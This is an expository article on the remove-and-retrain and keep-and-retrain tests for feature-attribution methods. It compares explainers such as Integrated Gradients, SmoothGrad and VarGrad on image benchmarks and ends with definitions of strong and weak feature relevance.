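# Keep-and-retrain and remove-and-retrain: two tests of feature attributions

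## Feature attributions and the remove-and-retrain test

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for its contribution to the prediction. Features can be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. A method that computes the scores is called an explainer. Researchers have proposed many explainers, and two of them will usually give different scores for the same prediction, so anyone relying on the scores needs a way to tell good ones from bad.

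Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests whether an explainer has picked out features that matter. The tester deletes the features with the highest scores, trains a new model on what remains, and takes a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the explainer did so. Keep-and-retrain (KAR, or KEAR in some papers) keeps only the highest-scored features, and the good result is that accuracy stays high. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) describes both tests but is almost entirely about ROAR.

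### What an explainer produces

When a classifier labels a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten 3 from the standard MNIST collection, an explainer returns 784 scores, one per pixel, which people usually view as a heatmap over the digit. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) use this case in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to explain what a heatmap should contain. A useful map marks the horizontal bar and the empty space on the left, where an 8 has strokes. A map that highlights the whole digit is of little use, because the highlighted pixels alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The scores also depend on the class being explained. When Samek and colleagues computed a map of a 3 for the class 9, the gap at the upper left got a negative score, because a 9 would have a stroke there to close its loop, and the gap at the lower left got a positive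 one.

Six explainers matter for what follows. In the formulas, $S(x)$ is the model's score for the class in question, $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of the input $x$, and $e_i$ is the score that the explainer gives to that feature. The simplest explainer is the gradient:

$$e_i = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient at pixel $i$ measures how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. It is positive if brightening the pixel raises the score and negative if brightening lowers it. The sign can therefore depend on lighting as much as on the object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball, which has positive gradients when it is white on a dark background and negative ones when it is dark on a bright background.

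The gradient fails where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a model of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, but the curve is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their own explainer, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input:

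$$e_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in the output. With many features, the scores always sum to $S(x) - S(x')$, and some can be negative.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which changes how the gradient is computed, so the result is no longer a true gradient. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative. The ordinary gradient travels backwards through the network and stops at units that output zero. Guided Backprop also stops it wherever the backward signal is negative, so that only evidence in favour of the class gets through. Pixel scores can still be negative because the last step back to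 the image passes through the first layer's weights, and no ReLU comes after it.

The other three are wrappers around an explainer of this kind. They add random noise to the input $n$ times, compute the scores $e_i^{(1)}, \dots, e_i^{(n)}$ of the noisy copies, and combine them. SmoothGrad takes the mean. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance:

$$\text{SmoothGrad} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} e_i^{(k)} \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \big(e_i^{(k)}\big)^2$$

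$$\text{VarGrad} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \big(e_i^{(k)}\big)^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} e_i^{(k)}\Big)^2$$

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) gives the variance in expanded form, as SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad. If two noisy copies give a pixel the scores +3 and −3, SmoothGrad returns 0, and both SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad return 9. If the scores are +2 and +2, SmoothGrad returns 2, SmoothGrad-Squared returns 4 and VarGrad returns 0. In Hooker and colleagues' images, the means were typically much smaller than the mean squares, as in the first example, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were nearly equal.

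The gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad give signed scores, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give magnitudes, which are never negative. A pixel with a large negative score falls at the bottom of a signed ranking but near the top of a magnitude ranking, which orders pixels by the absolute size of their scores.

### Why there is no answer key

We can't test an explainer by comparing its scores with the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct ones. Hooker and colleagues point out that someone who already knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the paradox of explanation evaluation.

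Human judgement is a poor way to check a feature attribution. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that a person may expect a car classifier to rely on the car and mark down a heatmap that highlights the road, even if the classifier is really using the road. A plausible heatmap is also weak evidence that the attribution is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the Guided Backprop maps hardly changed. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced images strikingly similar to some explainers' heatmaps.

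Another approach is to require explainers to satisfy mathematical axioms, such as the rule that scores must sum to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach because every empirical test they could think of mixed up the side effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the explainer. But axioms do not settle which explainer to use either, because several explainers can satisfy the same axioms and still give different scores for the same prediction, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the criteria now used for attributions and for selected sets of features still conflict.

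### Deletion without retraining

Most empirical tests therefore ask for something weaker than correct scores. If the highest-scored features really drive the prediction, then the prediction should suffer when they go. Samek and colleagues gave this idea its standard form. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, sorted the regions from most to least relevant, and overwrote them one after another with random values, up to 100 regions or 15.7% of the image. After each step they recorded the classifier's output. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps and $f$ is the output for the class, their summary measure is the average drop:

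$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A larger value indicates a better explainer. Samek and colleagues reported the values relative to a random ordering of regions, and a gradient-based heatmap scored below random order on one of their three datasets. Petsiuk and colleagues use a similar measure, the deletion metric, which is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed. With a good explainer, the probability of "goldfish" for a picture of a goldfish drops early, so the area is small.

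These tests take little compute because they run the existing model on altered images without retraining it. But the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. When the output drops, the deletion may have removed information the model was using, or it may have produced an input so unfamiliar that the output means little. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in the insertion metric, which adds pixels to a blank canvas. If the visible patch happens to be oval, the classifier may label it a balloon.

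Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and gave the result to a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It misclassified the image whether they had covered the most relevant parts, the least relevant or random ones, and it labelled the version with random black squares a crossword puzzle. They then ran a deletion test on four sets of scores for the same network. One set came from applying LIME, an explainer that switches image regions on and off, to the network itself, two came from applying LIME to other networks, and one was random. All four flipped the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not separate an explanation of the right model from random numbers and was not measuring the quality of explanations. When Jain and colleagues trained the network on images with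 half of the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable under deletion.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, reached 76.68% accuracy on intact test images. When they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to about 0.5%, close to guessing. New networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. So the remaining tenth of the pixels held most of the information a network needs to recognise the object, and most of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are much alike, so a random tenth of them still samples the whole scene.

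### The procedure

Remove-and-retrain builds this remedy into the test. For image data it runs as follows.

1. Train a model on the intact data.
2. Run the explainer on every image in both the training set and the test set. In the pseudo-code of Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, the explainer scores each image for the class that the model predicts, which need not be the true one.
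3. Sort the pixels of each image by score and replace the top fraction $t$ with a fill value, the mean of each colour channel. Every image gets its own mask, the record of which pixels went and which stayed.
4. Train a new model of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average. The average is the removal accuracy.
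5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several fractions. Hooker and colleagues used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
6. Put other rankings, which do not depend on the model, through the same steps and compare.

The altered image is $x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot \mu$, where $m$ is the mask (1 for removed pixels, 0 for kept ones), $\mu$ is the channel means, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The training images need the same treatment as the test images because a network that has never been trained on grey patches treats them as just another colour, and only training can make it disregard them. The test needs several removal fractions because accuracy may barely change at 30% but fall steeply at 70%, once the last copies of some information are gone.

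The two controls are a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges. Neither uses any information about the model, so Hooker and colleagues hold that an explainer with access to the trained weights should lower accuracy more than either control. The random baseline is also needed to interpret removal accuracy. For example, 63% is a poor result if deleting the same number of pixels at random leads to 60%.

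That scale depends on how the random pixels are chosen. Song and colleagues compared deleting scattered random pixels with deleting a single random rectangle of the same total area on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. With half of each image deleted, the retrained accuracy was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% deleted, it was 61.95% and 5.33%. Neither method uses any information about the model, yet under the test's rules the rectangle counts as a far better explainer. Hooker and colleagues used scattered pixels, so an explainer that beats their baseline may owe part of its lead to deleting pixels in compact blocks.

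The main practical objection is the amount of computation required. A deletion test without retraining needs scores for some test images, while remove-and-retrain on ImageNet needs them for all 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images before any retraining. To test 18 explainers on three datasets, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, including those for keep-and-retrain. At five networks each, that makes 2,700 training runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, still ranks the two retraining tests among the more defensible criteria because they control for unfamiliar inputs, but it adds that researchers have applied them only at small scale. *H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a new explainer, rejects ordinary deletion because it causes distribution shift and remove-and-retrain because it takes too much computation. It instead uses ROAD, a test from *A Consistent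 and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022). ROAD keeps the original model and fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels.

### A dataset with a known answer

Before they turned to photographs, Hooker and colleagues checked the test on artificial data, where they did have an answer key. Each example has 16 features, and the formula for an example $x$ and its label $y$ is

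$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The numbers $z$ and $\eta$ are drawn at random for each example, and $\epsilon$ is further noise. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are fixed, with 16 entries each, and only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero. The label depends on $z$ alone, and $z$ affects only the first four features, so only those four are informative.

They fitted a linear model by least squares and tried three rankings of the features: the true one, a random one, and the true one reversed, which puts all twelve uninformative features first. The reversed ranking is the worst possible explainer, and a sound test should expose it. The test without retraining failed to do so, because accuracy fell early, as if the first features deleted were important, although none of them carries $z$.

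This happens because the shared noise $\eta$ in the formula is roughly ten times as strong as the signal in the features, and the linear model can recover $z$ only by weighting features against each other so that $\eta$ cancels. The uninformative features help cancel it, so if some of them are replaced with a constant, the old weights no longer balance and much of the noise reaches the output. A retrained model finds new weights for the remaining features, and four are enough to cancel the noise. With retraining, accuracy under the upside-down ranking therefore stayed level until 75% of the features (twelve of sixteen) were gone, and fell only once the deletions reached the informative ones. Under the true ranking, the first quarter of the deletions removes all information about $z$, so retraining cannot recover it.

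The example strongly supports retraining, but it supports the test as a whole less strongly because the model is linear and the worst ranking is as wrong as a ranking can be. Hooker and colleagues also conclude from the example that the test has a limitation. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

### The result for common explainers

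Few people expected the test's results on photographs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks retrained after deleting the 90% of pixels that each ranking placed highest. Lower accuracy indicates a better explainer. Food 101 contains pictures of dishes, and Birdsnap contains pictures of birds. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are applied here to the plain gradient.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
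|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random baseline | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

At this fraction, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random deletion, by between 3 and 22 percentage points, and worse than the edge filter. These gaps are much larger than the noise of training, which was 0.13 points over five runs for the random baseline on ImageNet. The differences shrink at smaller fractions, and with 10% of pixels deleted, Guided Backprop was slightly ahead of random on all three datasets. Averaging the gradient with plain SmoothGrad did not help, since accuracy on Food 101 was still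 83.14%, almost as high as with intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, however, beat the random baseline by a wide margin everywhere. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two seemed to delete whole objects, while the others made small holes all over the image, but did not determine why.

The main result in 2019 was that three of the best-known explainers did no better than chance, and later authors have disputed what it means. Removing the pixels these explainers ranked highest took away less class information than removing randomly chosen pixels, but this does not establish that the original network made no use of the highly ranked pixels. Cai and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to the signed ranking, which leaves pixels with large negative scores in place. Rong and colleagues found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class to the retrained model,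 and Song and colleagues found that blurring a heatmap tends to improve its result. Gevaert and colleagues left remove-and-retrain out of their comparison of tests because, they argue, a retrained model can turn to other parts of the image, so the test measures what is in the data rather than what the explained model used.

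## The keep-and-retrain test and its first results

Keep-and-retrain trains a new network on only the highest-scored pixels. Hooker and colleagues reported their results for this test in the appendix of their 2019 paper and judged it a poor way to tell explainers apart. Cai and colleagues later argued that it is more reliable than remove-and-retrain. The accuracies in the 2019 appendix support only part of Hooker and colleagues' judgment.

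### The procedure

The keep test has the same steps as remove-and-retrain until the tester has sorted each image's pixels by score. The remaining steps are below.

1. Keep the top fraction $k$ of the pixels in each image and replace all the others with the mean of each colour channel.
2. Retrain and test on the altered images as in the removal test. The average accuracy of the five new networks is the keep accuracy.
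3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for the same five fractions as in the removal test, from 10 to 90%.
4. Put the two controls, the random ranking and the Sobel edge filter, through the same steps. A good explainer should give a higher keep accuracy than either.

Both tests cut the same sorted list and discard opposite parts of it. In the removal test, the altered image is $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot\mu$, where the mask $m$ marks the pixels above the cut. The keep test swaps the two parts:

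$$x_{\text{keep}} = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot\mu$$

The two images add up to $x + \mu$, so every pixel of the original survives in exactly one of them.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, numbered from the highest score to the lowest. Keeping the top 10% leaves pixel 1. Deleting the top 10% leaves pixels 2 to 10, and deleting the top 90% leaves pixel 10. Accuracy depends heavily on how much of the image is left, so a network that sees only pixel 1 should be compared with one that sees only pixel 10. Results for "top 10% kept" should therefore be compared with results for "top 90% deleted".

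Keeping the top 10% is the same as deleting the bottom 90%. A keep test of any ranking is therefore a removal test of the reversed ranking, except that the good result is high accuracy instead of low accuracy. In the artificial data, for example, only four of the 16 features carry the label. Deleting the top quarter under the true ranking removes those four and leaves the other twelve. Keeping the top three quarters under the reversed ranking leaves the same twelve. A retrained model can only guess in either case, which counts in favour of the true ranking in the removal test and against the reversed ranking in the keep test.

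The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines the keep test as the dual of the removal test. The tester retains only the top $k$% of features, and the model should still be able to learn from them if the attribution is faithful. The survey includes a comparison with random deletion in the removal test but mentions no baseline for the keep test. Without one, the criterion is too easy to meet, because networks learn well from a random tenth of the pixels in ImageNet. The survey also describes two similar measures that don't require retraining. Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain.

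### Fraction kept and fraction deleted

Papers label the results of the keep test differently. In Hooker and colleagues' table and chart, "10%" means 10% kept in the keep test and 10% deleted in the removal test, so their keep curves rise from left to right as more of each image remains. Cai and colleagues define the keep test as deletion from the bottom of the ranking upwards and plot both tests by the fraction deleted, so their keep curves fall from left to right. Their "90%" in the keep test corresponds to Hooker and colleagues' "10%".

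Confusing the two conventions can reverse a result. On Birdsnap, the random baseline in the keep test is 37.24% when a tenth of the pixels are kept and 59.92% when a tenth are deleted. An explainer with a keep accuracy of 50% would be well above the first baseline and well below the second.

With a random ranking, the two tests are the same experiment. Hooker and colleagues drew their random masks by giving every pixel the same chance of being kept, regardless of the image. Keeping a random 10% of pixels is therefore equivalent to removing a random 90%, and the retrained networks should do equally well. On ImageNet they reached 63.60% accuracy in the keep test and 63.53% in the removal test. The figures were 68.13% and 68.37% on Food 101, and 37.24% and 38.12% on Birdsnap. Cai and colleagues report one set of random results for both tests.

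These pairs repeat the same experiment, so the gap within each pair gives a rough measure of noise. The largest gap at any fraction is 0.88 points, on Birdsnap, which has the smallest test set, at 2,443 photographs. With a test set that small, sampling alone can shift an accuracy near 50% by about a point. A difference of two or three points between explainers on Birdsnap therefore means little, but ten points is much larger than the noise.

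### The verdict of 2019

Hooker and colleagues used half of their 2,700 training runs for the keep test but reported the results in two short paragraphs and a chart. They conclude that the keep test is "a poor discriminator between estimators", because the base explainers and their variants all perform in a similar range. They add that it is easier to identify features to keep than to identify the features whose removal does the most damage.

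The table gives the accuracies behind this conclusion for the two smaller datasets, with a tenth of each image left. It covers the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and inside the three noise-adding wrappers. Higher accuracy is better in the "top 10% kept" columns and worse in the "top 90% deleted" columns.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% deleted | Food 101, top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% deleted |
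|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 65.36 | 64.54 | 83.27 | 82.90 |
| SmoothGrad on gradient | 64.64 | 65.02 | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 | 82.35 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 62.59 | 59.76 | 77.31 | 75.69 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients | 55.89 | 14.93 | 72.93 | 27.81 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradient | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 |
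| VarGrad on Integrated Gradients | 55.21 | 16.43 | 73.65 | 25.15 |
| VarGrad on gradient | 55.03 | 9.23 | 74.24 | 15.69 |
| SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop | 52.86 | 47.71 | 71.44 | 69.19 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Guided Backprop | 49.32 | 5.21 | 68.10 | 24.95 |
| VarGrad on Guided Backprop | 47.76 | 5.20 | 67.08 | 23.88 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.81 | 44.33 | 69.08 | 69.58 |
| Random baseline | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |

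The explainers' accuracies do lie closer together in the keep test than in the removal test. On Birdsnap, the twelve explainers span 17.6 points in the keep test, from 47.76% to 65.36%, and 59.8 points in the removal test. The next table gives this range, the highest accuracy minus the lowest, for every fraction.

| Pixels deleted | Birdsnap, keep test | Birdsnap, removal test | Food 101, keep test | Food 101, removal test |
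|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 27.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 42.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 9.9 | 50.4 | 8.1 | 19.2 |
| 70% | 13.2 | 56.3 | 10.9 | 45.0 |
| 90% | 17.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 | 74.8 |

The removal test has the wider spread in every row, so the comparison Hooker and colleagues drew is correct. But the keep test still separates explainers clearly when little of the image is left, with a spread of 17.6 points, about twenty times the largest gap between the paired random results. It separates them less clearly when most of the image is left. With 10% of the pixels deleted on Food 101, the best and worst explainers are only 4 points apart.

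The keep test also leaves less room for an explainer to improve on chance. On Birdsnap, accuracy is 37.24% with a random tenth of the pixels and 66.65% with intact images, so even a perfect ranking could hardly gain more than 29.4 points over the random baseline. VarGrad on Guided Backprop achieved 36% of that gain and SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients achieved 96%, so the explainers differ widely by this measure. The difference between intact images and the random baseline is 16.4 points on Food 101 and only 13.1 points on ImageNet, where a random tenth of the pixels preserves so much information that good rankings are bound to score similarly.

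Keep accuracies can also be very low. Reversing the ranking from VarGrad on Guided Backprop and using it in the keep test would retrain the networks on the same images that gave 5.20% accuracy in the removal test. None of the twelve explainers ranks pixels that badly, so their keep accuracies stay well above that level. The narrow range therefore partly reflects which explainers Hooker and colleagues chose. Cai and colleagues object separately that the verdict mixes results for signed scores with results for magnitudes.

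The results give more support to the claim that the keep test is easier. With 10% of the pixels kept, all twelve explainers beat the random baseline on Birdsnap, by at least 10.5 points, and ten of them beat it on Food 101. With the top 90% deleted, only six of the twelve beat it on either dataset. The edge filter, which doesn't use the model, also beats the random baseline on Birdsnap by 7.6 points in the keep test. So an explainer can beat the random baseline in the keep test without reflecting the model at all, and the edge filter is the more demanding control.

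### Nearly opposite orders

The order of the explainers, which the appendix does not discuss, matters more than the spread. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients ranks first of the twelve explainers in the keep test and second from last in the removal test. VarGrad on Guided Backprop ranks last in the keep test and first in the removal test. Spearman's rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. With a tenth of the image left, the correlation between the two tests' rankings is −0.90 on Birdsnap and −0.76 on Food 101.

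The numbers reverse because explainers with high accuracy in the keep test, where it is a success, tend to have high accuracy in the removal test too, where it is a failure. Plain SmoothGrad on the gradient is the extreme case. On Food 101, networks reached 83.30% in the keep test, with only the tenth of the pixels that it ranked highest, and 83.14% in the removal test, with only the tenth that it ranked lowest. Both figures are close to the 84.54% reached with intact images.

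The high keep accuracies are hard to explain by the content of the kept pixels alone. On Birdsnap, retraining on the tenth of the pixels chosen by SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients gave 65.36% accuracy, while retraining on a random nine tenths gave 59.92%. A random nine tenths of a photograph contains nearly everything in it, so the smaller selection can hardly contain more information about the bird. Scattered grey pixels may make training harder, and the pattern of kept and deleted pixels may itself reveal the class, as Rong and colleagues found. Either effect would raise an explainer's keep accuracy without showing that its scores are right.

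The ImageNet results follow the same pattern, with one odd figure. SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop beat random selection in the keep test, with 66.97% accuracy against 63.60%, but lost to it in the removal test, where lower accuracy is better, with 64.93% against 63.53%. VarGrad on the gradient did the opposite. Removing its top 90% of pixels reduced accuracy to 10.41%, far below random, but keeping its top 10% gave only 53.38%, ten points less than keeping a random 10%. Taken at face value, this means that the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most are less useful than random pixels when they are the only ones kept.

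The 53.38% figure needs caution because it does not fit the results around it. With 30% of the pixels kept, the same explainer reached 69.86% on ImageNet, almost 3 points above random, and it stayed ahead at 50% and 70%. It also beat random on Birdsnap and Food 101 with only 10% kept. A failed training run or a misprint could explain the discrepancy. Food 101 provides firmer evidence of a milder effect. On that dataset, VarGrad on Guided Backprop stayed within about a point of random at every fraction in the keep test, although it beat random by 44 points when its top 90% of pixels were removed.

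Someone choosing an explainer from these results would therefore make nearly opposite choices depending on the test. The same explainers so rarely achieve both high keep accuracy and low removal accuracy that the two cannot both measure one general quality of explanations. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on the gradient come closest to doing both. On Birdsnap and Food 101, they beat the random baseline in both tests with a tenth of the image left.

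### Keep-only tests in applied studies

Other researchers have trained new models on the features selected by an explanation without running a removal test, often for their own purposes. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists seven such studies from 2019 to 2023 in an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. The catalogue distinguishes this strategy from remove-and-retrain and describes it as knowledge distillation. Researchers measure how much performance remains after the data is reduced to the features that the explanation marks as important. The bibliography of the accompanying review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), shows that the studies' subjects range from job interviews to credit-card fraud.

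One of the seven, *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin, 2019), comes close to a keep-and-retrain test. It introduces two networks, IMV-Full and IMV-Tensor, that forecast a quantity from several time series and learn an importance score for each series during training. The researchers tried the networks on air pollution in Beijing, the output of an Italian solar plant and the temperature of a room. To check the scores, they ranked the input variables by importance, kept only the top half in each dataset and retrained the networks. They did the same for two earlier networks, DUAL and RETAIN, ranking the variables by each network's own measure of importance. As a further control, they retrained their own networks on the variables most strongly correlated with the target.

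The table gives the forecasting error (root mean squared error) with all variables and then with the top half. Lower is better.

| Network and ranking | Air pollution | Solar output | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor, own scores | 24.29 → 24.12 | 156.32 → 157.64 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| IMV-Tensor, correlation | 24.29 → 24.84 | 156.32 → 161.98 | 0.009 → 0.013 |
| IMV-Full, own scores | 24.47 → 24.32 | 157.32 → 162.14 | 0.015 → 0.015 |
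| IMV-Full, correlation | 24.47 → 25.14 | 157.32 → 165.04 | 0.015 → 0.016 |
| DUAL, own scores | 25.31 → 25.09 | 163.29 → 171.30 | 0.019 → 0.026 |
| RETAIN, own scores | 31.12 → 49.25 | 250.69 → 226.38 | 0.048 → 0.060 |

IMV-Tensor performed almost as well after losing half of its variables, and Guo and colleagues take this as support for its importance scores. The rows that compare a network's own scores with correlation are the best evidence, because only the ranking changes. The network's own scores did better in all six comparisons, though sometimes only narrowly. The comparison with DUAL and RETAIN is weaker evidence about the rankings, because the network changes too. RETAIN even improved on the solar data after losing half of its variables. Guo and colleagues did not test a random ranking, so their results do not show how well the networks would have performed with an arbitrary half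 of the variables.

Their design also differs from the image tests in that the importance scores apply to the whole dataset, so every example loses the same variables. The tester can drop those columns without choosing a fill value, and the pattern of deletions cannot differ between classes. However, the test evaluates a single choice of variables for the task, while the image tests evaluate a separate choice for every photograph.

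A second study from the catalogue, *Relevance-Based Data Masking* (Schiller, Huber and colleagues, 2020), uses a procedure that resembles a keep test, but its purpose is to speed up the training of networks that recognise facial expressions. The researchers trained one network, the Trainer, on a large collection of faces. They then used an explainer called deep Taylor decomposition to score how relevant each pixel in new images was to the Trainer's decisions, and set the pixels scored as irrelevant to zero. They trained a second network, the Trainee, on these masked images, and their experiments suggested that the masking helped it learn faster.

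Schiller and colleagues tested the Trainee on unmasked faces because they wanted a network that could work without the explainer. That suits their purpose but would confound a keep-and-retrain test, because the accuracy of a network trained only on masked images would depend on how well it handles whole images as well as on what the kept pixels contain. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) describes remove-and-retrain as having the same mismatch, with altered training images and an unmodified test set. Hooker and colleagues altered both sets to avoid this problem, so results from the two designs are not comparable even when both are called remove-and-retrain.

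The DFKI catalogue notes that both strategies, even when the tester follows the original design, measure only how informative an explainer's selected features are on average, because retraining yields one accuracy for a whole dataset. They do not directly assess the explanation of any single prediction, so an explainer with a high keep accuracy may still have picked the wrong pixels in a particular photograph.

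## What it means to find all task-relevant features

Cai and colleagues sum up the removal test with the question "Does the tested explainer identify all task-relevant features?" In their notation, deleting the top-ranked set $S$ from the full set of features $N$ should leave $I(N \setminus S; Y) \approx 0$. Here $Y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula does not define a relevant feature, but research on feature selection, the problem of choosing which inputs to give a model, provides an exact definition.

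### Strong and weak relevance

*Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives the standard definitions. Let $X_i$ be a feature, $R_i$ the set of all other features, and $S$ any subset of $R_i$, including the empty set.

A feature is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur together,

$$P(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i, R_i=r_i) \neq P(Y=y \mid R_i=r_i)$$

Someone who already knows every other feature can still learn something about the label from this one.

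A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but, for some subset $S$ and some values that can occur together,

$$P(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i, S=s) \neq P(Y=y \mid S=s)$$

The feature helps someone who knows only some of the others, or none of them, but the others together can replace it.

A feature is irrelevant if the two probabilities in the second formula are equal for every subset and all values, so that it never helps predict $Y$, whatever else is known. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) gives the same definitions in terms of conditional mutual information. Strong relevance means $I(X_i;Y \mid R_i) > 0$, and irrelevance means $I(X_i;Y \mid S) = 0$ for every $S$.

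Kohavi and John introduced two degrees of relevance because simpler definitions gave odd results. In their example, the label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits, A and B, is 1 (XOR). The data also contain a third random bit, C, and the opposites of B and C. If a relevant feature must be informative by itself, none of the five is relevant, because knowing any one of them leaves the label at 50:50. If it must add information to all the others, only A is relevant, because B and its opposite can replace each other. With two degrees, A is strongly relevant, B and its opposite are weakly relevant, and C and its opposite are irrelevant.

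A complete set contains every relevant feature, strong or weak. "Complete" has other meanings in this field. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calls a ranking complete if it orders all features without ties, and the "completeness" axiom for explainers requires scores to sum to the change in the output. A ranking or a set of scores can be complete in these senses without identifying the relevant features.

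### An example with four features

The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Feature X1 is a bit that matches the label 90% of the time, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. X3 matches the label 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of X1's errors given the label. X4 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the label and the other features.

X3 is strongly relevant because it changes the probability of the label even when all the other features are known. If X1 and X2 are both 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Learning X3 changes this to

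$$P(Y=1 \mid X_1=1, X_3=1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 0.955$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_1=1, X_3=0) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.794$$

The table applies the definitions to all four features. It shows how observing each feature changes the probability that the label is 1.

| Feature | All other features known | No other feature known | Status |
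|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | no change, since X2 has the same value | 50% → 90% or 10% | weakly relevant |
| X2 | no change, since X1 has the same value | 50% → 90% or 10% | weakly relevant |
| X3 | 90% → 95.5% or 79.4% | 50% → 70% or 30% | strongly relevant |
| X4 | no change | no change | irrelevant |

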